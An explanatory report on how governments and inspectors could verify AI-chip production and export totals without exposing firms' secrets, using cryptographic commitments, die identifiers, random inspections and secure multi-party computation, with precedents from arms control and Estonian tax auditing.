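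The withdrawals probably matter less for AI chips than for most industries, because with three memory makers and one dominant foundry, no total could have met the third condition anyway. Failing the test also didn't make an exchange illegal. WSTS, for example, has for decades released figures that are only weeks old. The companies would have to argue that their exchange did more good than harm.

People disagree about how strict the new guidance should be. *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, describes most information sharing as good for competition and defends the old safe harbour. The case of Agri Stats, which collected data from meat producers, is less reassuring. According to American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record*, the Department of Justice alleged that the company's reports helped producers raise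 prices and cut output, and the two sides recently settled. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) found that in early 2026 the agencies were still pursuing cases over the sharing of sensitive information.

Competition law would be a much bigger obstacle if foundries tried to agree on a production cap themselves, since an agreement between rivals to limit output is a classic cartel. AI developers have asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would let them slow down together, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Governments would therefore need to set any cap on chips and write the reporting duty into law. They could also withhold the totals from the companies, which don't need them to comply.

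### What a total can check

Totals are most useful for checking a limit on a whole country. John Moolenaar proposed one in an August 2025 letter as chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). The limit would cap China's total computing power at 10% of the United States', counting the chips it makes and the chips it buys. BIS would consider how much each licence would add to China's total.

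To check this limit, BIS wouldn't need to know which American company owned which chips. Each chip designer could multiply the number of chips of each type it had sold in a country by their computing power and report only the total. For example, 100,000 chips with one unit of computing power each and 50,000 with two units each would total 200,000 units. This total would hide the designer's product mix, much as totals under the ozone treaty hide the tonnes of each chemical.

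China's own production would be harder to establish. Moolenaar's proposal is for national export controls, so China would have no duty to report, and BIS would rely on yearly estimates from intelligence agencies. If the United States had 10 million units of computing power, China's limit would be one million. China could then buy 800,000 units if it made 200,000 itself, but only 200,000 if it made 800,000. Published estimates of how many Ascend chips Huawei made in 2025 differ by about that much, and the letter uses the lowest. An error that large would change how much China could buy far more than any noise a statistician would add.

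Under an international agreement, China would declare its own total, but an inspector or auditor would still have to see each foundry's records, because adding up the foundries' counts doesn't correct a false one. Reporting only totals can still limit what other companies and governments learn from the check.

Totals also can't show where chips went missing. If a distributor sells 10,000 accelerators to a forbidden buyer instead of the declared one, the totals for production and sales don't change. Comparing totals from different stages could show that chips had gone missing, but the verifier would need serial numbers and records of individual shipments to find out where. A total can't identify a suspicious buyer, and neither can the medians that the Commerce Department published after its 2021 questionnaire. Totals can even hide a loss, if one data centre reports 10,000 accelerators that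 it doesn't have while another 10,000 disappear on their way to a different one.

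## Can a firm fix its records in place without showing them?

A foundry could keep its production records private but publish a short code, called a commitment, that fixes their contents. If somebody later altered an entry, the records would no longer match the code, and a verifier that opened them years later would notice. The foundry wouldn't have to trust an auditor, and a carefully prepared code would reveal nothing about its output. But a matching code doesn't show that the records were true in the first place, because a foundry can commit to false records just as easily.

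### How four dies become one code

Commitments rely on hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a code of fixed length. A common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one letter gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a code to an unpredictable text, or to find two texts with the same code. Finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

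A foundry could hash its whole record as one file, but it would then have to show the whole file to prove anything about one die. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented, avoids this. Here is one for four dies, with invented three-character codes:

```
                 9f2  (root)
               /     \
            4be       d07
           /   \     /   \
         a31   6c8  e5f   27b
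        die 1 die 2 die 3 die 4
```

The foundry hashes each die's entry, so that "die 4, passed" becomes 27b. It then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 4be and d07. It hashes those two together to get the root, 9f2, and publishes it.

Suppose a verifier later wants proof that the record lists die 4 as a pass. The foundry hands over die 4's entry and two other codes, e5f and 4be. The verifier hashes the entry to get 27b, hashes e5f and 27b together to get d07, and hashes 4be and d07 together to get 9f2. The last result matches the published root, so the entry was in the record.

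If somebody had changed "passed" to "failed", the entry would no longer give 27b, and the verifier's calculation wouldn't end at 9f2. The foundry couldn't hide the change by supplying different codes, because it would have to find ones that still produced the old root.

Merkle trees work well for large records. A tree for the 600,000 dies in the invented order has 20 levels above its entries, so a proof needs only 20 codes, or 640 bytes.

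### The serial numbers inside the silicon

A verifier holding a chip has to know which entry in the firm's records belongs to it. Many chips carry an identifier that test equipment writes into fuses on the die. Texas Instruments' *Die-ID Registers* describes a 64-bit number that contains the die's lot (a group of wafers that go through the plant together), its wafer number and its position on the wafer. The company programs this number during the initial test. An industry standard from 2013 sets a general format for such identifiers, and Electronic Products & Technology (2017) explains that manufacturers use them to trace faults in finished products back to fabrication.

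Nvidia's chips have identifiers too. U-Boot, a program that starts up small computers, contains code that assembles the identifier of Nvidia's older Tegra processors from the plant, lot, wafer and position on the wafer. Nvidia's *System ECID Information* describes a 512-bit identifier that software can read on its car computers. Nvidia's data-centre accelerators very probably have a similar identifier.

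These identifiers are hard to forge because nobody can restore a blown fuse. A smuggler could garble the number by blowing more fuses. But according to the blogger nacicankaya, changing it to a chosen value would require opening the package and reworking the die with an ion beam, which a laboratory could detect.

### Why each entry needs a secret random number

Identifiers like these are easy to guess. The Tegra lot code has five characters, each a letter or a digit, which allows about 60 million lots. With 25 wafers per lot and 60 dies per wafer, there are about 91 billion possible identifiers, and a good gaming graphics card can hash that many in well under a minute.

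This matters because every proof reveals codes for other dies. In the four-die example, a verifier that checks die 4 also receives e5f, the code for die 3. It can hash every possible entry for that die, once with "passed" and once with "failed", until one gives e5f. Then it knows whether die 3 works.

If the entries are in order, the verifier can learn much more. It can predict the identifiers of the two dies that the code 4be covers, so it has only four combinations of pass and fail to try. Even a code that covers 32 dies has only about 4.3 billion combinations. A proof about one die could therefore reveal the test results for most of its 60-die wafer, and so the yield.

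To prevent this, the foundry adds a different secret random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveals that number only when it opens the entry. A 256-bit number makes guessing infeasible. The foundry has to keep these numbers for as long as it might need to open the record, because without them it can't prove what the entries said. It could generate them all from one secret key, but anyone who stole the key could start guessing entries again.

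### What the publication dates reveal

The number and timing of published roots can also reveal output. If a foundry published one for every lot of 25 wafers, the invented order of 10,000 wafers would produce 400 roots, which anyone could count. Varying the batch size helps, but investors would still notice if roots that used to appear twice a week began to appear every day. The length of a proof is another clue, because a proof with 20 codes normally comes from a tree with between about 524,000 and 1,049,000 entries.

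The foundry can fix both problems easily. It can publish one root at the same hour every week, even if it has made nothing, and pad every tree to the same size with blank entries. Each blank gets its own random number, so its code looks like any other. The fixed size has to be large enough for the busiest week, because a sudden increase would reveal record production.

### The proposal for TSMC

nacicankaya has proposed that TSMC put the identifiers of all its chips into a Merkle tree and publish a new root whenever it adds a batch. The identifiers would stay private, though cleared inspectors might see them if necessary. The aims are to stop insiders from altering evidence to help smugglers, and to give future verifiers a list of existing chips that neither the United States nor China controls.

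The strongest part of the proposal is its argument for starting soon. A root proves only that a record existed when the foundry published the root, so insiders could have edited older records before then. A root published before a dispute is also more credible than one TSMC publishes under government pressure.

According to the proposal, the commitment would cost practically nothing and reveal no sensitive information. It would take little computing, since a laptop can hash 600,000 entries in about a second. Web browsers already rely on Merkle trees in Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that identify websites. But TSMC's staff would have to collect the data, guard the random numbers for years, and correct honest mistakes by adding new entries instead of changing old ones. The commitment would keep sensitive information secret only with the precautions above. The proposal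 keeps batch sizes undisclosed but doesn't mention random numbers, padding or a fixed schedule.

It is also uncertain whether TSMC has the record. The proposal's title says that it "most definitely" does, but the text says "in all likelihood". TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* describes manufacturing systems that cover every stage from wafer to packaging. This is consistent with TSMC keeping an archive of die identifiers but doesn't confirm it.

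Other companies may hold some of the data, because test equipment writes the identifiers and TSMC doesn't do all the testing. KYEC, a Taiwanese test company, probes AI chips while they are still on the wafer. Taipei Times (2025) reports that KYEC also does final tests for TSMC and Nvidia. In August 2025 Digitimes attributed a rise in wafer-probe revenue at Xintec, another test company, partly to more outsourcing from TSMC. Engineers need the identifiers to trace faults, so somebody must have them, but TSMC might have to ask its test companies or customers for a complete set.

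No foundry, including TSMC, appears to have responded publicly. The closest thing to support from the industry is a talk by Prabhu Jayanna of AMD at a 2025 trade conference, which SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026) summarises. Jayanna wanted every major manufacturing step to leave an unalterable record, protected by hashes or digital signatures and checked by outside auditors. The purpose was to assure customers that chips are genuine, and Jayanna didn't propose that foundries publish roots.

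Like an audit of the foundry alone, the TSMC record would do little to enforce national export controls, because it wouldn't show who bought a chip. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* described an alleged scheme in which a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China. Investigators could use TSMC's record to identify a seized chip, but they would need the sales and shipping records to find out who diverted it. Nvidia and the server makers could commit to those records in the same way.

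### Where the idea comes from

Arms-control researchers developed this approach for governments that won't say where their weapons are. In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences suggested using cryptography for declarations of nuclear stockpiles. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) proposed that states commit early to the number, type and location of their warheads and reveal selected entries later.

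*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) describes a version for North Korea. The United States had asked for a full declaration of nuclear sites at the start, but North Korea feared that the declaration would become a list of targets if the talks failed. Under the escrow, North Korea would at first hand over only a root.

The tree would have an entry for each of 151,200 points on a map of the country, though the researchers expected only 100 to 200 sites. Every other entry would commit to there being no site at that point. North Korea could then prove that a particular place was or wasn't in its declaration without revealing anything about the rest. The four-die tree can prove only that a die is in the record, not that it is absent. A foundry could make it possible to prove absence by giving every position on every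 wafer its own entry.

North Korea would open the declaration in steps:

1. At the start, the United States gets the root.
2. When both sides agree to discuss a site, North Korea reveals its location, type and status.
3. Before an inspection, it reveals how many warheads and missiles are there, and how much uranium and plutonium. A separate hash inside the site's entry protects these figures until then.
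4. Inspectors compare the figures with what they find.

Each match would give the United States more confidence in the entries it hadn't seen, especially if it could choose sites at random. If it suspected a site was undeclared, it could name the coordinates and ask North Korea to open the entry for that site. If the declaration had no such entry, that would trigger a special inspection.

The escrow lets rivals postpone the dangerous disclosure without letting either side alter its records in the meantime. A foundry could use it to delay disclosing yields by putting each die's identifier and design in the outer layer of an entry, and the test result and customer in inner layers. It could then open the test results a year later, once the yields were out of date. But a verifier of an international production cap would discover any false accounting a year late, when the hidden accelerators might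 already have trained several AI models.

*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) extends the escrow to track individual warheads. Each new commitment builds on the previous one for the same warhead, so a state can't rewrite that warhead's history. The system can handle several updates a day. It combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither country has to trust the other's. An agreement with China could add SM3, the Chinese standard hash function. The project team showed a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but there is no public sign that any government has adopted it.

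### False and incomplete records

A foundry that logs good dies as failures can hash that false record and publish a valid root. A commitment guarantees neither of the two properties that Philippe and colleagues distinguish in a declaration: correctness, meaning that its entries are true, and completeness, meaning that nothing is missing.

nacicankaya calls a fraudulent original record a "somewhat contrived" threat, because TSMC would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is reasonable for chips TSMC made years ago, but much less so for chips made under a production cap, when a foundry or its government would have an obvious motive to cheat.

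Perry makes a better argument for trusting the records. The United States and Russia need accurate databases of their own warheads, because a mistake could mean losing one, and keeping a second, false database would be risky. Similarly, a foundry's engineers can't improve a process with false test results. A foundry that wanted to cheat would have to keep two sets of records, and many of its staff might notice.

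Commitments make falsifying records harder because the foundry must submit its figures before it knows what inspectors will check, as with a nuclear mailbox declaration. If a seized accelerator were later found to contain a die that the foundry had recorded as a failure, the foundry couldn't quietly change the entry.

A foundry might also leave whole wafers out of the record. Hardware-security researchers call unauthorised extra production "overbuilding", and *ICtoken* (2024) proposes to prevent it with locks that keep unregistered chips from working. These locks protect a chip designer from a dishonest foundry, but they wouldn't help a verifier if the two colluded, because the designer could unlock the chips.

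### Checking chips against the record

Inspectors looking for unrecorded chips have to start with the chips, just as auditors trace wafers back to the records. They would pick accelerators at random in a data centre, read their identifiers and ask the foundry to prove that each one is in the record.

Both sides need to trust the selection. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, suggests using publicly available random number generators to choose which missile silos a state should show to be empty. Inspectors could use one to choose a rack, a server and a slot.

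If 1% of the chips are unrecorded, inspectors who check 300 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one unrecorded chip, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. In the hypothetical order of 210,000 accelerators, 1% is 2,100. If only 0.1%, or 210 accelerators, were unrecorded, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same chance of finding one.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for verifying rules on AI training, assumes that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, one inspector could do 300 checks in less than four months. Shavit suggests that owners who don't want inspectors in their data centres could send the selected chips to a neutral site.

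For national export controls, Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year. Five million chips would require 4,200 inspections a year, nearly three times the roughly 1,500 checks that BIS makes on all controlled goods. Grunewald therefore proposes that accredited private auditors do the work. They would look for missing declared chips, but could also check identifiers against a foundry's record on the same visits.

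Inspectors have to read the identifier from the silicon, because labels are easy to fake. The US Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in the server case set up thousands of non-working replicas for inspections. To prepare for a Commerce Department visit, two people allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of them. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that video inspections would be even easier to fool. A more sophisticated replica could send a real chip's identifier, so inspectors should also run a calculation that only a working accelerator could finish in time.

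Random checks can find only chips that inspectors can select. If the owner of the 2,100 unrecorded accelerators moved nine-tenths of them to a secret site, only about 0.1% of the chips still open to inspection would be unrecorded, and 300 checks would have only a 26% chance of finding one. If the owner moved them all, every check would pass. Shavit's proposal includes monitoring of the chip supply chain for this reason, and Baker treats chips at undeclared locations as a separate violation to detect. To find such chips, a verifier would need evidence from outside the foundry's record, such as the memory makers' count of the stacks they sold.

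## Can firms' records be matched without anyone seeing them?

A commitment fixes one company's record, but a verifier looking for missing dies has to compare that record with another company's. An auditor could make the comparison, but would then know both companies' secrets. Secure multi-party computation removes the need for an auditor by letting several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their inputs.

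The right technique depends on the question. Secret sharing gives a joint total, private set intersection finds identifiers that are missing from a list, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that hidden records comply with a rule.

### Adding numbers that nobody can see

Suppose three memory makers sold 50, 30 and 20 stacks and want to reveal only the total. Each firm splits its figure into three shares and sends one to each of three servers run by different organisations. Two of the shares are random numbers below 1,000, and the third is chosen so that all three add up to the firm's figure. The addition ignores thousands, so 1,050 counts as 50.

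| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 712 | 105 | 233 | 1,050, so 50 |
| Maker B | 481 | 926 | 623 | 2,030, so 30 |
| Maker C | 68 | 377 | 575 | 1,020, so 20 |
| Server's total | 261 | 408 | 431 | 1,100, so 100 |

Each server adds up the shares it received and publishes only the result. Someone who saw two of Maker A's shares, 712 and 105, would learn nothing about its sales, because the third share could be any number from 0 to 999. But if all three servers pooled their shares, they could recover every figure. Computing the total this way doesn't make it any safer to publish.

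Servers can add shares without contacting one another, but they have to exchange messages to multiply or compare hidden numbers, which makes complicated calculations much slower. Volgushev, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) report in *Conclave* that general-purpose systems at the time could handle only a few thousand records when matching entries from different lists.

### Finding the entries that are missing

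Private set intersection is designed for matching, so it is much faster. In a common version, each company turns its identifiers into numbers, raises each number to a secret power, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. The result is the same whichever company's secret power is applied first.

Here is an example with a small prime, 23. A die's number is 4, the foundry's secret power is 3 and the packager's is 5.

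- The foundry calculates 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. The packager raises 18 to the power 5 and gets a remainder of 3.
- The packager calculates 4⁵ = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 12. The foundry raises 12 to the power 3 and also gets a remainder of 3.

The two numbers match, so the die is on both lists. A die on only one list would produce a number with no match. If the companies shuffle the numbers before returning them, they can count the matches without learning which dies matched.

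Exchanging ordinary hashes wouldn't be safe, because chip identifiers are easy to guess. If the companies use secret powers, a guesser would also need the other company's power, which is infeasible to work out when the prime is hundreds of digits long.

### Proving that the accounts balance

A packager could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the dies it packaged and scrapped add up to the dies it received, without revealing any of the three counts. It hides each count *n* with a random number *r*:

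**code = 2ⁿ × 3ʳ, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23**

Suppose the packager received nine dies, packaged seven and scrapped two, and chose the random numbers 6, 1 and 2. The three codes are then 4, 16 and 13. Multiplying codes adds both the counts and the random numbers inside them. The packager therefore reveals only the difference between the first random number and the sum of the other two, which is 3.

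The verifier calculates 16 × 13 × 3³ = 5,616. The remainder is 4, the same as the code for the dies received, so the counts balance.

With numbers this small, the packager could cheat by finding other counts that give the same codes. Real systems use numbers far too large for that. They also need a proof that no count is negative, because otherwise a packager could balance its accounts by entering a negative number of scrapped dies.

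More flexible systems can prove that a whole program ran correctly on hidden data. A foundry could use one to show that its recorded output was below a cap, though the proof wouldn't show that the records were accurate.

### Matching 420,000 dies

Suppose the foundry with the invented order ships all 420,000 good dies to one packager. The packager lists 412,000 as packaged and 7,500 as scrapped, which makes 419,500. The two companies enter their identifiers, and the verifier learns that 500 dies are missing.

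Subtracting one total from the other would have given the same answer. But if the packager had also received 500 dies that the foundry never declared, both totals would be 420,000. Matching the identifiers would still reveal the 500 missing dies and the 500 undeclared ones.

What each party learns depends on the version they use:

| Party | Ordinary matching | Matching with hidden volumes |
|---|---|---|
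| Foundry | The packager's list has 419,500 entries, and 419,500 match | Nothing, unless the parties agree to give it the missing identifiers |
| Packager | The foundry's list has 420,000 entries, and 419,500 match | Nothing |
| Verifier | 500 are missing, and both volumes if it takes part | 500 are missing |

The foundry and packager already know most of this, because the foundry delivered the dies to the packager. They want to keep the volumes from the verifier and from any rival that helps to run the servers. The packager also wants to keep its loss rate from the foundry. If it submitted scrapped dies as a separate list, the foundry would learn that the packager had lost 1.8% of the dies, so the packager should submit one combined list.

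Volgushev and colleagues note that researchers usually treat list sizes as public. To hide the volumes, each company can pad its list to a fixed length, say 600,000, with entries that carry a hidden mark identifying them as fake. If the result includes the number of matches, 419,500, it still reveals very nearly the volume. The servers therefore have to keep that number in shares as well, and reveal only the difference between it and the hidden number of dies shipped.

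Hiding the size of a list could also let a party secretly enter every possible identifier and find out what is on the other list. *Bounded Size-Hiding Private Set Intersection* (Bradley, Faber and Tsudik, 2016) describes this risk and proposes an upper limit on the number of entries. A limit of 600,000 would rule out trying billions of identifiers, but a packager that knew the wafer numbers could still list all 600,000 positions on the 10,000 wafers. The calculation should therefore ignore padding and treat every other unmatched entry as a discrepancy. The packager would then have to explain the 180,000 unmatched dies that it had claimed to receive.

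Repeated queries can also reveal confidential information. If a verifier matched the whole list and then matched it again without one customer's dies, the change in the number of matches would reveal the size of that customer's order. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2022) examines how an attacker can use the number of matches to infer whether a particular entry is on the other list. The parties could commit to their lists beforehand and allow one run per quarter, and the servers could refuse any others. The parties could also reveal only whether the number missing was below an agreed limit.

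Secure computation could keep even the foundry's yield secret from the verifier. The foundry would enter a record for each of the 600,000 candidate dies, with the pass or fail result hidden, and the servers would check that every die had been shipped, stored or destroyed. However, an inspector who watched the rejects being destroyed could still work out the yield by counting them.

### Estonia's trial with tax records

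The closest precedent is an Estonian trial of secure computation for matching sellers' and buyers' tax records. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues describe it in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid value-added tax (VAT), partly because companies left sales out of their tax returns. In 2013 the government proposed that companies report their transactions with each partner whenever these exceeded €1,000 in a month, so that the tax board could compare each seller's invoices with the buyer's.

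Companies complained about the cost and the security of the database. The Estonian Traders Association pointed out that many people left the tax board for other jobs, and one of them might copy the data for a future business. In December 2013 the president vetoed the law, objecting to "a database containing almost all of Estonia's business secrets".

Bogdanov and colleagues, most of whom worked for the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, then built a prototype with the tax board's help. Under their design, each company would split its invoice figures into shares and send them to three servers. The tax board would run one, the Traders Association another, and a registry agency under the justice ministry the third. The servers would look for:

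- buyers that claimed more purchases from a seller than the seller had declared;
- companies whose listed invoices made up a suspiciously small part of their declared sales, for example less than 30%;
- trading partners of companies that had already raised suspicion.

Tax officials would see only the risk scores and then ask for the detailed records of suspicious companies. The other two organisations could block queries that they hadn't agreed to. The prototype took three and a half person-months to analyse and build, and the developers had no special training in cryptography.

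The researchers estimated that three servers costing about €20,000 could process a month of Estonian VAT data, or 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, in ten days. They based this estimate on artificial data for up to about 2,000 companies. Officials were comfortable with the cost of the hardware but uneasy about the prototype's speed, because the tax board's existing system took three days. The researchers thought they could make the prototype about ten times faster.

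The tax board accepted that the security was better than existing technology could offer, but didn't adopt the system. Its analysts didn't want to reveal their methods for detecting fraud to the organisations running the other servers. The president also let through a revised law that gave companies more time and dealt with other concerns. The tax board could then go ahead with an unencrypted database, which it planned to introduce in late 2014.

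A chip verifier would have less reason than the tax board to keep its method secret, because everyone knows that the dies shipped should equal the dies packaged, scrapped or in storage. However, the tax board had little need for the more complicated system once it could lawfully collect the records, and BIS is in a similar position with national export controls. A verifier under an international agreement might never get the power to collect a foreign foundry's records, so it would have a stronger reason to use secure computation.

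### Systems that companies use

J.P. Morgan uses secure computation to match clients who want to buy a stock with clients who want to sell it. Investors worry that if news of a large order gets out, the price will move against them. *Prime Match* (Polychroniadou, Asharov and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, in which clients submit encrypted orders through a web browser. If one client wants to buy 100 shares and another wants to sell 200, the system reveals a match for 100. If there is no match, neither client learns about the other's order.

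The bank has used Prime Match since September 2021. It handles about ten different stocks a second, with around ten clients a day. The design protects against clients who cheat but assumes that the bank follows the rules, because clients generally trust it and regulators watch it closely. The client selling 200 shares can still tell from the result that the other client wanted exactly 100.

Google's system is more like matching lists of dies. An advertiser knows who bought a product, and Google knows who saw the advertisement. Ion, Kreuter and colleagues explain in *On Deploying Secure Computing* that the two companies use the secret-power method to learn how many people saw the advertisement and bought the product, and how much those people spent. A typical pair of companies does this about 1,000 times a day, with around 100,000 entries on each list.

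Each run takes about 74 seconds and costs less than a tenth of a cent. If time and cost grow in proportion to list size, matching 420,000 dies would take about five minutes and cost about a third of a cent. However, Google's method reveals the number of matches. The best general method that can hide this number costs about 20 times as much, so the same match would cost about seven cents.

Matching records among more than two parties is now practical too. *Breaking Free* (2024) reports combining three lists of about a million entries each in 96 seconds on a local network. *Multi-Party Private Set Operations from Predicative Zero-Sharing* (2025) reports that computing a count and a sum across several parties' lists takes only about twice the resources of finding the matches. A foundry, a packager and a server maker could therefore compare their records together.

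The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay, but had difficulty persuading employers to take part because they feared lawsuits if their payroll data got out. At first, no outside organisation was willing to hold the data. Boston University then offered a version of secret sharing in which employers disguised their pay totals with random numbers. The university handled the disguised totals, and only the council could decrypt the random numbers.

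In 2017 the system covered 166,705 employees at 114 companies, about 16% of the Greater Boston workforce, according to Lapets, Jansen and colleagues in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*. It was still in use in 2023, when Boston University announced the latest results in *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*.

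The arithmetic was easy, but the project took two years to go from idea to working system. In *PETs in Practice*, Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the time needed to reassure companies and make the software work with ordinary browsers and spreadsheets. They also note that the university and the council could in theory have combined their data to see individual companies' figures. Employers relied on the two organisations' reputations, and on the legal trouble the organisations would face, to prevent this.

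### Secure hardware

Two companies could instead use confidential computing, in which they send encrypted records to a single computer with a protected area inside its processor. The processor would decrypt the records only in that area, run a program that both companies had approved, and produce a signed record of which program it had run. Even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to see inside the protected area.

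Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues note in *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (2024) that confidential-computing hardware can be more efficient than secret sharing, but that users have to trust its maker as well as the cryptography. This is awkward when the firms under inspection make chips. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators support confidential computing, but TSMC manufactures them, so an inspector using them to check TSMC would rely on hardware TSMC had made, while an Intel processor would come from one of TSMC's rivals.

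In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) says confidential computing is probably good enough to protect commercial secrets, but warns against relying on current versions to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. Confidential computing could therefore suit national export controls, where BIS and a foundry might both accept an American processor. For agreements between great powers, Harack suggests a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee, and cryptographic commitments to show that each side has supplied its original data.

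### What zero-knowledge proofs cost

*Confidentiality-Preserving Verifiable Business Processes through Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kiesel and Heiss, 2025) measures how much computation is needed for proofs about a production process. Its example is the carbon footprint of a car. A supplier has to report the emissions from its parts but doesn't want to reveal how much energy or material it used. It would first show its calculation method to a certification agency for approval, and could then send the carmaker each result with a proof that it had used that method.

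For a process with 30 steps, they got these results on an 8-core Apple processor with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Approach | Time without proofs | Time to make the proofs | Size of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One proof for all 30 steps | 0.06 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.24 MB |
| A chain in which each proof includes the one before | 2.2 seconds | 3.5 minutes | 7.3 MB |
| Separate proofs, combined at the end | 1.9 seconds | 7.7 minutes | 14.35 MB |

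Checking took less than a second in every case. In the two slower approaches, the proofs for longer processes exceeded the 4-megabyte limit of common business software. The chain resembles a chip supply chain, since a packager could build on the foundry's proof and a server maker on the packager's. But each step only multiplied an amount by an emission factor and added the result to a total, so these times don't show how long a proof about 420,000 dies would take.

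In *Optimistic Verifiable Claims* (2026), Corn, Rožman and Podržaj consider a customer who wants a price for a manufacturing job without revealing the design. They note that zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computing and effort for many companies to use in everyday bidding. In their less demanding alternative, the customer commits to the design and makes a claim about it, such as how much material it needs. Nobody else sees the design before the manufacturer wins the job, and it becomes public only if the manufacturer disputes the claim.

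They tested this with a 6.4-megabyte 3D-printing file on three blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers maintain. On the cheapest, a job without a dispute cost $2.87 and a fully disputed one cost $19.73. On Ethereum, the most expensive, the same jobs cost $7,207 and $49,660. A foundry wouldn't want to publish its yields to settle a dispute, so it would probably prefer to pay for a proof. A verifier that checks production every quarter can also wait hours for a proof, which a company bidding for work may be unable to do.

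### Could chip companies rely on it?

Collusion could defeat the system in two ways. The organisations running the servers could pool their shares to read the companies' secrets. Fabianek and colleagues say the need to rule this out makes the technology hard to introduce where many organisations are involved. Alternatively, the foundry and packager could both leave the same 30,000 dies off their lists, and the servers would find no discrepancy between them.

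Rivalry between governments would help protect the companies' secrets. Under an international agreement, the United States could run one server and China another, and neither would want to give the other its shares. Some protocols keep the inputs private as long as one participant is honest, so TSMC could run a third server and would have to trust only itself. According to Volgushev and colleagues, protection against participants who break the rules makes the calculation at least seven times as expensive. Even if that protection multiplied the cost by a hundred, matching the invented order would cost only about seven dollars.

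Cryptography can't prevent companies from agreeing on false lists, so a verifier would still need the memory makers' counts and some checks on real chips.

Differences in record-keeping could cause many false alarms. A foundry might identify a die by its lot, wafer and position, while a packager uses its own batch number. Ion and colleagues assume that both lists use the same identifiers, and treat finding common ones as a separate problem. Even with shared identifiers, if one entry in a thousand contained a mistake, 420 dies in the invented order would seem to be missing, almost as many as the 500 that really were missing. A common format would help, as would a practice run in which the foundry and packager compared records privately and corrected their mistakes.

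Someone has to look at the records to investigate a real discrepancy. But the servers could release just the 500 missing identifiers, about 0.1% of those in the order, and the foundry would have to produce shipping records only for those dies. The Estonian plan was much like this, with detailed records requested only from suspicious companies. The missing dies' customers would probably still lose their anonymity.

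The parties would also have to agree in advance on what triggers an investigation. Corn and colleagues warn that someone might start a dispute just to see a secret design, and a rival government could do the same to see production records. An automatic trigger, such as more than 200 missing dies, would make this harder. Under an international agreement, the foundry's government would also have to promise access before anyone knew whose dies were missing.

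Officials and lawyers may still be reluctant to rely on mathematics they can't follow. The head of Estonia's tax board called Cybernetica's system "the fairytale technology", according to ArcticStartup. A foundry's lawyers would also have to decide whether sending shares of a customer's data to outside servers breaks a confidentiality agreement, even if nobody can read them.

Most officials couldn't check the mathematics behind such a system themselves, but they could rely on experts, as they already do for online banking. Ion and colleagues emphasise that a simple method is easier to explain, test and audit. The parties could also test the system on invented records with known errors to see whether it finds the errors.

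Estonia's tax board eventually allowed the technology to be used on real data, after an audit of the code. The country's data protection agency had already decided that the law on personal data didn't apply to this kind of processing. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians used the technology in 2015 to link individual tax payments with university records and find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time.

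### Has anyone tried it with AI chips?

There is no public sign that anyone has built or piloted such a system for AI chip production. Harack describes a recent demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation. The demonstration concerned AI models rather than production records.

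Governments have tried similar methods on trade data. In 2022 the statistical offices of the United States, the Netherlands, Italy and the United Kingdom joined a United Nations pilot. *UN Global Expo Highlights UN Privacy-Enhancing Technology Lab Participation*, from the U.S. Census Bureau, described how researchers could analyse trade data they couldn't see. But the data was already public, as Information Age reported in *UN launches privacy lab pilot to unlock cross-border data sharing benefits*, so the pilot didn't test whether governments would trust the system with confidential data.

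Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that proposals for AI treaties depend on tools that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including privacy-preserving verification. This seems too pessimistic about matching lists privately, which Google has done for years, but fair about a system that rival governments would trust. A foundry and a packager could test the matching on an old product's records with a friendly government. The Estonian prototype suggests that the software might take a few months to build, but in Boston, winning over the companies and getting the system running took two years.
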